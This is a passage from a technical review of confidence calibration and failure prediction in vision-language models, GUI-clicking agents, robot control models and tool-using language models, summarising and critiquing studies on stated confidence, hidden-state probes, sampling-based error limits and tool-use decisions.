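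The models fell into three groups. Instruction-tuned models follow requests without a long reasoning phase, text-reasoning models write out their reasoning in words, and visual-reasoning models also work with images as they reason. These are the ECEs over all of IsoBench:

| Model | Type | ECE, image | ECE, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 0.110 | 0.058 |
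| o1 | Text reasoning | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | Text reasoning | 0.364 | 0.120 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | Text reasoning | 0.462 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.467 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3 78B | Instruction-tuned | 0.412 | 0.198 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.411 | 0.372 |

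Nine of the ten models were worse calibrated on images than on text, and the average ECE was 0.32 for images and 0.18 for text. This is probably because accuracy fell but stated confidence didn't. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with images. It got 60.3% right with images, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its stated confidence there averaged about 96%.

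Xuan and colleagues also tested the models on five established datasets, covering university-level questions (MMMU-Pro), videos, visual facts and two kinds of visual mathematics. Most ECEs outside the visual-reasoning group were above 0.25. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, o1 and o4-mini had similar accuracy (51% and 52%) but different ECEs (0.447 and 0.327), while o3 got 56% right with an ECE of only 0.111. Putting the whole question inside the image instead of typing it made both accuracy and calibration worse, even for o3 and o4-mini.

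Two closed models from one company are too little evidence to conclude that reasoning with images fixes calibration. OpenAI may also have trained them differently in other ways. ECE doesn't measure ranking, so these results don't show whether the overconfident models still gave their wrong image answers lower confidence than their right ones.

The researchers then tried to improve confidence by prompting alone. Their two-stage method first prompts the model to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description. The model then does the task in a second turn and gives a final confidence rating that takes the first into account. In the chart example, the model can report low confidence in the height of a bar before it starts calculating.

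On IsoBench images, the method reduced ECE from 0.467 to 0.424 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 0.431 to 0.365 for the 72B version. Asking for confidence in a separate turn after the answer, without the description, gave ECEs of 0.436 and 0.402. The larger model's accuracy also rose by 3.3 percentage points, which could account for half of the drop in its ECE. Its ECE was still well above the 0.200 it had when given the same problems as text.

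### Training confidence to follow the visible evidence

A developer can also train a model to lower its confidence when the relevant part of an image is hard to see. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, did this by adding noise to images. Their method has four steps:

1. Take an image with a question and an answer, find the object they refer to, and mark its exact outline with a mask $m$, which is 1 inside the object and 0 elsewhere.
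2. Choose a confidence label $c$ between 0% and 100%, and add random noise in $T_c$ small steps, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest number of steps allowed:

$$T_c=T_{\max}\left(1-\frac{c}{100}\right)$$

3. Combine the noisy image $v_{T_c}$ with the original $v_0$, so that only the object is degraded:

$$v=m\odot v_{T_c}+(1-m)\odot v_0$$

4. Fine-tune the model to state $c$ when asked how certain the answer is, then train it further to prefer $c$ to the opposite value, $100\%-c$.

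Zhao and colleagues tested four models on questions about whether an object was in the image, what it looked like and how it related to other objects. ECE fell in all 20 combinations of model and test, and the average fell from 0.37 to 0.30. The size of the drop varied. On one test, Phi-3.5-vision's ECE fell from 0.180 to 0.095, while Qwen2-VL's fell only from 0.412 to 0.405.

Adding noise to the whole image instead of the object didn't help, and neither did the same training on clean images. This suggests that the model has to learn which part of the image matters for the answer. But the labels only approximate the chance of being right. A half-noised steak may still be obvious and a half-noised road sign may be unreadable, yet both get a label of 50%. At exactly 50%, the preferred and rejected values are the same, so the model learns nothing from step 4's preference training. The method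 deals with objects that are hard to see, so it may not help when a model misreads a sharp chart.

### Does stated confidence depend on the reasoning?

If a model's confidence reflected how it reached its answer, misreading the image should lower that confidence. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* with Qwen3-VL-4B and with VL-Calibration-4B, a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to state better-calibrated confidence. Both models write a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer, then a confidence from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues call everything before the confidence a trajectory, although no agent or tool is involved.

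They ran three tests:

- **Swapping.** They replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version and measured how far the distribution of confidence scores moved. When they swapped the description, the base model's scores barely moved in about 40% of cases, and the calibrated model's in 82% to 90%. For reasoning, the figures were 18% to 23% and 34% to 48%.
- **Masking.** They blocked the model's access to a growing share of its own text. Confidence fell slightly as they masked up to 75% of it, then rose when they masked it all.
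- **Hesitation.** They measured confidence just before and just after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". It changed by 0.02 or less (on a scale from 0 to 1) in 78.5% of cases for the base model and 49.0% for the calibrated one. Neither showed a consistent drop.

Yang and colleagues turned two of these tests into a measure, the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS). TGS-self compares average confidence when the model can and can't access its own text $\tau$:

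$$\text{TGS-self}=\mathbb E\bigl[\mu(C\mid\tau)-\mu(C\mid\tau_{\text{masked}})\bigr]$$

Here $\mu(C)$ is the expected confidence, from 0 to 1. TGS-pair compares confidence after a good version of one part and after a version with a single planted error. Let $v^{+}$ be a correct description of the image and $v^{-}$ the same description with the error. With the reasoning $r$ and the answer $a$ held fixed, the score for the description is

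$$\text{TGS-pair}_{\text{vis}}=\mathbb E\bigl[\mu(C\mid v^{+},r,a)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[\mu(C\mid v^{-},r,a)\bigr]$$

The other two versions do the same for the reasoning and the answer. These are the averages over ten sets of visual questions, mostly mathematical, for models of two sizes:

| Model | AUROC | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.537 | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
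| The same, after calibration training | 0.764 | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.561 | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| The same, after calibration training | 0.768 | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

After calibration training, stated confidence predicted correctness much better, but both TGS measures fell. Yang and colleagues conclude that such training can make confidence depend even less on the reasoning. A model could produce both results by learning how often it succeeds on each kind of question, without checking each answer.

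The evidence that training makes the problem worse is weaker than it appears from these figures. TGS-self compares a model's average confidence with and without its reasoning. If the model were perfectly calibrated in both cases, both averages would equal its accuracy and TGS-self would be zero, even if the reasoning raised confidence in every right answer and lowered it in every wrong one. TGS-self could therefore fall towards zero because training had successfully calibrated an overconfident model.

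The swapping test has a different problem, because the researchers averaged the changes in the calibrated model's separate confidences for vision and reasoning. A new description should mainly affect the visual confidence, so averaging makes the total change look smaller. TGS-pair avoids both problems, but it fell by only 0.006 for the 4B model, and it rose by 0.006 instead when a smaller model wrote the good versions.

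The low level of TGS-pair is more convincing than the change. A planted error lowered confidence by only 5 to 8 percentage points on average, and errors in the description had the least effect. This is the closest published result to the misread chart example, but there the wrong reading leads to a wrong answer. Here the answer stays the same, so a model that had checked that answer against the image could reasonably remain confident.

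### Sampling and probes in vision-language models

The signals that don't depend on the model's stated number have done better on some visual tasks. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, compared them on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the image. These are the AUROCs:

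| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Across four datasets and three models, the probe beat token probabilities in 7 of 12 comparisons. With PaliGemma, however, token probabilities did better both on general questions about images (AUROC 0.892 versus 0.795) and on questions about text in images (0.859 versus 0.806). Mann and colleagues also found that how sharply a model's attention focused on one part of the image barely predicted whether its answer was right, so a heat map of that attention is a poor guide to confidence.

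As in the chart example, samples can all agree on a wrong answer. When all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. A system that answered only when all ten agreed would therefore still get about one in eleven of its answers wrong.

A model's activations can contain the correct answer even when its output is wrong. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images altered so that the correct count differed from the familiar one. When Qwen models gave the familiar count, a probe at an intermediate layer still assigned the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B version and 62.5% for the 7B version. Later layers then favoured the familiar count. In these cases the encoder has captured the information needed for the true count, and a probe might detect a conflict between the two counts that the output doesn't show.

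*CLOSE* (2026) gives more direct evidence that activations add information beyond the model's output probabilities. It asked the model whether each object in an image description was in the image, and used the probability of "yes" to tell real objects from hallucinated ones. Among objects with similar probabilities, this gave an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.77, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.65 to 0.86. The best layers were about halfway through the network, as in Kale's text experiments. Mann and colleagues, however, recommend layers near the end for their three models, so a developer can't assume that the same depth will work.

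Probes can also work before the model writes anything. Kogilathota and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on 10,000 questions from six datasets. A probe at the last token of the question predicted hallucinated answers with an average AUROC of 0.87, well above the 0.63 to 0.70 that Kale found for pre-solution probes on text. The higher score may be due more to the test than to the use of images. The six datasets differ in difficulty and format, so a probe can do well by detecting which one a question came from. A probe that used only the image still averaged 0.69. Without the question, it could only have picked up that some images tend to come with errors.

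In image descriptions, a simpler shortcut is an object's position in the text. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that models hallucinate more objects later in a description. Across six models, position detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.80 without using the image or the words, while the best of five methods based on internal signals reached 0.81. When the researchers removed the sentences before an object, the scores of the two attention-based methods fell, and position alone explained 93% of the fall for one method and 98% for the other.

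Those methods need no training, so the result doesn't show that trained probes use the same shortcut. But it does mean that a probe for image descriptions should outperform word position alone before anyone concludes that it uses the image. More encouragingly, *VIB-Probe* (2026) reports that its trained detector stayed accurate on degraded images.

### Can a probe trained on text be used on images?

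All of these probes were trained on examples with images. No published study appears to have trained a correctness probe on text questions and then tested it, unchanged, on questions about images. Such a probe might fail, since correctness probes often don't transfer even from one text task to another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found this across seven datasets.

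The closest evidence is about which parts of a model to read the signals from. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied text models and the vision-language models built from them. For each attention head, a small component that selects information from earlier tokens, they trained a classifier to tell truthful answers from hallucinated ones. They call the classifier's accuracy the head's "Truth Score".

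The heads that scored well in the text model also tended to score well in the vision models built from it, with correlations of about 0.77 to 0.98. The correlation between the text model Vicuna and its descendants was still 0.51 to 0.64 when the datasets and kinds of input differed. It was close to zero between Vicuna and an unrelated text model. The scores were likely similar in Vicuna and its descendants because adding vision changed the weights of these heads very little.

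Choi and colleagues then used the text model's scores to strengthen the best heads in the vision models. In LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions, this lowered the share of sentences with a hallucinated object from 23.0% to 17.4%, while using LLaVA-1.5's own scores lowered it only to 21.6%. Accuracy on POPE changed little, by less than a percentage point in seven of eight comparisons.

This shows that the location of useful information can carry over from text to images. The researchers didn't test whether a trained probe also carries over, because they fitted new classifiers to each model and reused only the classifiers' accuracies. The same head could separate right from wrong answers along different directions in the two models, and a probe trained on one would then be useless on the other.

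A direct test would be fairly easy because a vision-language model also accepts plain text. A researcher could train a probe on the model's answers to the text versions of IsoBench problems, then apply it without retraining to the model's answers to the image versions. Since the problems are the same, any loss in AUROC would come from the change in format, not subject.

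## Can a model tell when a click or a movement will miss?

An agent that operates a computer has to turn an instruction such as "open the export menu" into a position on the screen, a task called graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. Many models write the position as text, one digit at a time, so a developer can apply the same confidence signals to a click as to an answer in words. But any click inside the target is correct, and neither token probabilities nor exact agreement between samples takes that into account.

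In each click study below, the model gets one screenshot and one instruction and makes a single click, which either lands in the target or misses. These studies don't test whether an agent chose the right thing to click or finished its task.

### Why some digits matter more than others

Suppose a screen is 1,000 units wide and a button covers horizontal positions 480 to 530. If the model gives 50 a probability of 100% as the first two digits and spreads its probability evenly over all ten last digits, the click lands between 500 and 509 and always hits the button. If the model instead splits its probability evenly between 5 and 6 for the first digit and gives 02 a probability of 100% as the last two, the click lands at 502 or 602 and misses half the time.

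| Measure | Last digit uncertain | First digit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the button | 100% | 50% |
| Token probability of the position | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expected share of samples at any one position | 10% | 50% |
| Average entropy of the three digits | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Entropy weighted by place value | 0.02 | 0.62 |

Token probability, exact agreement and average entropy all rate the click that can't miss as the less certain one. Only the last row gets the order right. It uses place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE), which Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, define for a three-digit position as

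$$\text{PACE}=-\frac{100H_1+10H_2+H_3}{111}$$

Here $H_1$, $H_2$ and $H_3$ are the entropies of the model's probabilities for the first, second and third digits. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means more confidence. The full score is the average of the scores for the horizontal and vertical positions. PACE requires the token probabilities but no extra samples or training.

Li and colleagues compare two real clicks by EvoCUA-8B in a statistics program, one correct and one wrong. The correct click had an entropy of 0.19 for the first digit and 2.29 for the last, while the wrong one had 2.06 and 0.27. A plain average made the correct click look more uncertain (1.41 against 0.92), and weighting the digits by place value reversed the order (0.35 against 1.90). When asked whether its click was correct, the model gave a probability of 0.98 both times.

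They tested the score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 instructions for professional software with small, crowded targets. These are the AUROCs for the three main models:

| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated score from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Probability of "correct" when asked | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Scatter of ten sampled clicks | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
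| Average entropy, whole response | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Average entropy, position digits only | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

Stated confidence scores were worse than guessing for all three models. Using only the position digits instead of the whole response raised the average AUROC by 0.034, and weighting those digits added another 0.022. Weighting helped most with large misses, but for misses under 50 pixels, the unweighted average worked better for two of the three models.

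The formula also penalises harmless differences near round numbers. Positions 499 and 500 are neighbours but differ in every digit, so a model that splits its probability between them gets a low PACE score. The method also requires a fixed scale and a separate token for each digit, which not all models use.

PACE ranks clicks but doesn't give a probability of success, and ordinary token probabilities are a poor substitute for one. MAI-UI-8B's token probability, averaged over the whole response, was 0.95 on the easier ScreenSpot-v2, where the model hit 95% of targets, and 0.94 on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it hit 49%.

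### Does the best signal stay the best?

A developer choosing a signal needs to know whether a result for one model will hold for another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on four open-weight models and four datasets. It also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with eight methods that need only a model's output.

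In 13 of the 16 combinations of open model and dataset, the method with the highest AUROC was a hidden-state probe or a related method that measures how unusual an activation vector is, with values between 0.76 and 0.89. The best verbalised method in each combination scored only 0.52 to 0.72. Probes therefore beat stated confidence on clicks, as they did in Kale's text experiments. But the researchers fitted the probes to labelled clicks from each dataset, so the result shows that the method carries over without showing that a probe already trained on other data would.

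Kumar and colleagues used rank correlations to test whether the methods kept the same order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation between pairs of open-model combinations was 0.705, and it reached 0.969 for one model on two datasets. The average between the largest open model and the closed models was 0.08, with individual values from −0.76 to 0.88. Correlations based on eight methods are noisy, but a developer can't rely on an open model's ranking to choose a signal for a closed one.

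On the closed models, verbalised confidence was the best method in 6 of 12 combinations. Its AUROC reached 0.966 for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2, but this may not show how well it detects ordinary misses. Gemini hit only 45% of the targets, while the much smaller open models hit 88% or more. A problem with the coordinate format or image handling could explain Gemini's low hit rate, and the resulting errors might be unusually easy to detect.

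The best method also depends on what counts as a bad error. Clicking just outside a button may do nothing, while clicking a different button may delete a file. The same method was best at both separating hits from misses and ranking misses by size in only 2 of the 16 open-model combinations.

PACE came out after this benchmark, and Li and colleagues didn't test any probes, so it is unclear which works better on the same clicks.

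### From sampled clicks to an error limit

A ranking doesn't tell an agent when to click and when to hold back. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, turn the scatter of sampled clicks into a rule with a stated error limit. It has five steps:

1. Sample ten clicks for the same screenshot and instruction.
2. Divide the screen into patches 14 pixels wide, count the clicks in each, and join neighbouring patches with many clicks into regions.
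3. Score each region by its average density of clicks, and rescale the scores to shares $p_i$ that add up to one.
4. Combine three measures of scatter into one uncertainty score: $1-\sum_i p_i^2$ (weight 0.6), the entropy of the shares divided by its maximum (0.2), and how close the second region comes to the first (0.2).
5. On labelled examples, find the highest uncertainty at which the error rate among accepted clicks still stays within a chosen limit $\alpha$.

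For two regions with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the three measures are 0.42, 0.88 and 0.43, and the combined uncertainty is 0.51. The combined uncertainty stays low when the samples differ by only a few pixels, unlike a score based on exact agreement.

Step 5 has to allow for luck. If 20 of 100 accepted clicks in the labelled set are wrong, the true error rate could be higher than 20%. Wang and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest error rate that is still plausible given the count. With 95% confidence, it is about 28% in this example, so the threshold would meet a limit of 30% but not one of 25%. Even with no errors at all, a limit of 5% would take 59 accepted clicks. The guarantee is

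$$\Pr\bigl(\text{error rate among accepted clicks}\le\alpha\bigr)\ge 0.95$$

It assumes that new clicks come from the same mix of programs, screens and instructions as the labelled ones (statisticians call this exchangeability). A redesigned program could break this assumption. The limit applies to the average across all accepted clicks, so the error rate on payment buttons could be much higher.

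The proof also has a gap. It covers one threshold fixed in advance, but the algorithm tries every threshold and keeps the most permissive one that passes. This makes it more likely that a threshold passes by chance, and the method doesn't correct for that. In the researchers' tests on ScreenSpot-Pro, the error rates still stayed below the limits.

The error limits were loose. When SafeGround passed uncertain clicks to Gemini 3 Pro, its best result was 58.7% accuracy, using Holo1.5-7B with a limit of 34%. Holo1.5-7B alone reached 52.4%, and Gemini alone reached 53.3%. For another model, GTA1-7B, no threshold could meet a limit below 46%. Such limits are useful for deciding when to call a stronger model, but they are too loose for an agent that makes payments, because a third of its clicks could be wrong.

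The evidence also conflicts on whether measuring the scatter justifies drawing ten samples. Wang and colleagues found that scatter ranked clicks better than average token probability on all four models where they could compare the two. Li and colleagues found the opposite on all three of their models. One possible reason is that Wang's team scored a click drawn at random from the samples, while Li's scored the model's most likely click, which can be right even when the samples scatter.

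Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee by drawing a region that probably contains the target. In the simplest version, Kumar and colleagues measured how far labelled clicks fell from the centres of their targets, found the distance within which 90% of them fell, and drew a circle of that radius around each new click. If the new clicks resemble the labelled ones, about 90% of the circles contain the target's centre. For the open models on ScreenSpot-Pro, the radius was between 833 and 1,547 pixels. Even the smallest circle would span more than three quarters of the height of a 4K screen, so the guarantee can be of little use even when it holds. For one model, adjusting the radius to each click's uncertainty reduced it from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels.

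### Training a model to state its confidence in a click

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, compared token-probability and verbalised confidence with accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. Both were too high, for general-purpose models as well as for models built to operate screens. Their method, HyperClick, trains a model to write a position followed by a confidence $\hat c$. The reward has three parts, for the right format, for hitting the target and for accurate confidence:

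$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{correct}}+\bigl[1-(\hat c-C)^2\bigr]$$

The target value $C$ is 0 for a miss. For a hit, it depends on the horizontal and vertical distances $d_x$ and $d_y$ from the centre of a target of width $w$ and height $h$:

$$C=\exp\left(-\frac12\left[\left(\frac{d_x}{w/4}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d_y}{h/4}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

All three parts are needed. With the confidence reward alone, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell to 2.1%, because a miss with a stated confidence of 0 earned the full reward.

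On ScreenSpot-Pro, HyperClick had an ECE of 0.249, compared with 0.481 to 0.631 for three untreated models. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. HyperClick hit 48.2% of the targets, up from 26.8% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If stated confidence had stayed the same and had always been too high, the extra hits alone would have lowered ECE by 0.21, more than half of the actual drop of 0.38.

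The remaining error may be partly due to the training target, which Zhang and colleagues don't intend as a probability. A click at the middle of a button's edge is a hit but has a $C$ of only 0.14, and a hit near a corner has a $C$ of 0.02. A model that learned these values perfectly would be underconfident about many clicks that hit. They also trained a version with $C=1$ for every hit, which would be a better target for calibration, but they report only its accuracy.

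### Predicting when a robot will fail

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot by planning a short series of movements from camera images and an instruction. Once the robot has carried them out, the model plans again from new images. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that training a model to imitate demonstrations doesn't teach it whether its actions will succeed, so it can keep issuing confident actions after the robot drops the object.

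Most of this work predicts success on a whole task, such as putting a mushroom on a plate. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares a robot's reported confidence with whether it completes the task. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance that the current attempt will succeed, using a score learned only from successful demonstrations.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the outcome of a whole attempt, but its alarm is meant to come before the mistake. At each planning step, the probe, VLA-TuG, averages the VLA's activations separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. A small recurrent network combines these averages with a running summary of the attempt, then outputs a failure score and a probability for each of ten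 kinds of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. VLA-TuG raises the alarm when the failure score first exceeds a threshold.

The researchers trained the probe on failed attempts only up to the moment of failure, which Gemini 3.5 Flash had marked from video. Training on later steps would teach the probe to recognise failures that had already happened. When the researchers instead labelled every step of a failed attempt as failure, early detection in LIBERO-X, their largest simulated test, fell by 5% to 45%.

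To measure early detection, they averaged the percentage of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20 at most. SAFE is an earlier probe, and plan consistency checks whether successive plans agree:

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Plan consistency, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 28.0 |
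| Simulation, new combination | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 28.7 |
| Simulation, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 21.5 |
| Real robot, new task | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 | Not tested |

VLA-TuG lost much of its accuracy on new tasks, as many text probes do on new datasets, though it stayed well above chance in simulation. In the real-robot test, a Kinova arm made 399 attempts at eight tasks and failed 254 times. On a task left out of training, the probe was only slightly better than random alarms, and its small lead over SAFE disappeared when the researchers moved the marked failure times one second later. It identified the kind of failure correctly 54% of the time on familiar tasks but only 22% of the time on new real-robot tasks, where random guessing would get 20%.

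Podolinsky and colleagues also set the alarm threshold with a guarantee, and unlike SafeGround they correct for trying many thresholds. One setting allowed false alarms on at most 20% of successful attempts and required the probe to catch at least 35% of failures in time. The method certified a threshold in only 7 of 14 simulated runs and returned none in the rest. In those seven runs, both requirements held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm requirement held in five of the seven and the detection requirement in four. The real robot had too few successful attempts for a useful guarantee.

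In a few demonstrations, the researchers paused the robot at an alarm and moved its arm towards the target, and the robot then succeeded. They didn't measure how often such corrections work.

Predicting whether a single movement will fail, shortly before it happens, may be easier. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) uses a separate model to predict a compact representation of the scene just after the gripper closes, based on the current images and the planned movements. A logistic regression then estimates the chance that the grasp will fail. In 50 live attempts at each of four grasps, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.97, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for a score based only on the scene before the grasp. For boxes, the system caught every failed grasp but also stopped a quarter of the good ones. These scores cover only the grasp, not whether the robot then puts the object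 in the right place.

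## How does using a tool change a model's confidence?

A tool is a program, such as a search engine, a calculator or a weather service, that a language model can call by writing the program's name and inputs. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how many grand slams Serena Williams has won. The model calls a tennis database but enters the name of her sister, Venus. The database correctly returns Venus's total, so the user gets the wrong number.

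In this example, a confidence signal could refer to whether the model needed the database, whether it wrote the call correctly, or whether the final answer is right given what the database returned. A signal that works for one of these may fail for the others.

### Does the model need the tool?

The Meta-Cognition Trigger (MeCo) reads a model's activations to decide whether it should use a tool. Meta-cognition here means the model's assessment of what it can and can't do. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, describe a method with four steps:

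1. Collect questions with replies that say "Yes" or "No" to using a tool and briefly explain why. Run the model on each pair under two instructions, one that calls for strong meta-cognition and one for weak, and save the activations.
2. Subtract the paired activations and find the direction in which the differences vary most. This direction is the probe.
3. For a new question, ask the model whether it needs a tool, and measure how far the activation at the first token of its reply points along the probe.
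4. Compare this score with a threshold, one for "Yes" and another for "No". Correct "Yes" replies tend to score higher than incorrect ones, and correct "No" replies lower, so the thresholds help to catch doubtful decisions.

The researchers fitted the thresholds on labelled questions and tested the method on Metatool, a set of 1,040 questions that either do or don't call for a tool. These are the percentages of correct decisions when the prompt contained only an instruction and the question:

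| Model | The model's own reply | Probability of "Yes", with a threshold | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3 | 62.7 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8 | 73.7 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on tool decisions | 80.8 | 80.8 | 82.3 |

MeCo's large gain for Llama-3-8B mostly disappeared when the prompt also gave reasons for using tools and five examples, with MeCo reaching 65.0% compared with 63.5% for the probability of "Yes". Thresholds fitted on Metatool still worked without changes on new questions from a different source. They raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 65% to 72% on single questions and from 50% to 69% on conversations.

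However, the labels don't depend on the model, so a question about recent news counts as needing a search whichever model receives it. On the researchers' own set of search decisions, GPT-4-turbo scored 84% and the older GPT-3.5-turbo 86%, a difference they attribute to GPT-4-turbo's more recent knowledge. A model could therefore lose marks for correctly deciding that it already had the answer.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, avoid this problem by running each model on every question both with and without the tool. A model needs the tool if its score without it, $s_{\text{without}}$, is too low. The benefit of the tool is

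$$\Delta=s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{without}}$$

A search may return nothing useful to a model that needs help, or it may mislead a model that was right. When GPT-OSS-120B described people, places and other entities, search improved 44% of its weak descriptions but made 32% of its strong ones worse.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the same task without search and 0.86 when it always searched. When it could choose, it searched for 32% of the questions and scored 0.85. If it had chosen correctly every time, it would have searched for 39% of the questions and scored 0.94, so it searched almost often enough but for the wrong questions. Some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is luck, because picking the better of two noisy scores for each question raises the overall score even if search adds nothing.

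Wu and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the final-layer activations of six open models. For most of the models, a network trained to predict the need for a tool was more accurate than the model's own report, but predicting the benefit of using one remained difficult. Unlike need, benefit depends partly on what the tool will return, which the activations can't contain before the call.

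A model's stated confidence only weakly predicts whether looking up documents will help it answer. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for a provisional answer and their confidence in it, and retrieved documents only when that confidence was below a threshold. Low confidence predicted that documents would help with an AUROC of 0.628. The best threshold on validation questions was 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so the system retrieved documents unless the model claimed certainty, which GPT-5.5 rarely did. The method scored slightly higher on average than always retrieving documents (0.483 against 0.467), but the extra step of asking for a provisional answer raised token use by 28%.

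*Know Before You Fetch* (2026) found that a model's confidence before retrieval predicted whether one passage would help, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74, but was close to chance (0.44 to 0.58) at predicting whether five passages would help more than one. On two sets of questions, the retrieval system's similarity scores were better at this second prediction, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61. A system could therefore use the model's confidence to decide whether to search and the similarity scores to decide how many passages to read.

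### Do models act on signs of confidence?

Even an accurate confidence signal is useful only if it changes what the model does. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested this by editing the reasoning of nine open-weight models with access to a tool. They stopped each model just before the end of its reasoning, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let it continue. They then recorded whether the model answered or called the tool, without running the tool.

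They measured sensitivity and targeting. Sensitivity is the rate of tool calls after the doubtful sentence minus the rate after the confident one. Targeting is how many of the decisions that differed from the model's original one changed in the right direction, which is towards the tool on problems the model fails alone and away from it on problems it solves alone.

Across nine models and two sets of questions, the median sensitivity was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was 53 to 70 points. But a median of only 42% of the changed decisions went in the right direction. This is below 50% because most changes were towards using the tool, while the models could solve most of the problems without it. Random changes under the same conditions are a fairer comparison, and the models beat those by a median of just 2 points.

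Models might still use an accurate signal well. The inserted sentence was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about the model's chance of success. To target well, the model had to ignore the sentence whenever it was wrong. If a probe instead supplied the doubtful sentence only on problems the model was going to fail, a model that always followed it would make the right choice every time.

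The models' own decisions were slightly more informative. When no sentence was inserted, in 17 of 18 tests they called the tool more often on problems they failed alone than on problems they solved alone, by a median of 5.6 points. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that stated confidence predicted when each of the four models it tested declined to answer. Yet many models rely on themselves too much. When Saxena and Upadhyay offered models a free expert and the prompt said it would return a correct answer, the models still answered 19% to 96% of the problems themselves.

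### Is the tool call correct?

Once the model has written a call, the surrounding program can still decide not to run it. Model-internal confidence estimation (MICE), the method that Subramani and colleagues developed, estimates the chance that the call is correct. It combines token probabilities with signs of how the call took shape inside the network:

1. Let the model write the call $y$.
2. At each earlier layer $i$, convert the activations directly into tokens as if that layer were the last:

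$$y_t^{(i)}=\arg\max\bigl(\mathbf h_{t-1}^{(i)}W_{\text{out}}\bigr)$$

Here $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that normally turns the final layer's activations into scores for every possible token.

3. Use a separate language model to measure how similar each of these early versions is to the finished call.
4. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the call, leaving out the fixed formatting, to get the raw confidence.
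5. Train a classifier on the similarities and the raw confidence to predict whether the call is correct.

For a model with 32 layers, this gives 31 similarities and one raw confidence. The idea is that a call that emerges gradually over many layers may be more reliable than one that changes completely in the last few.

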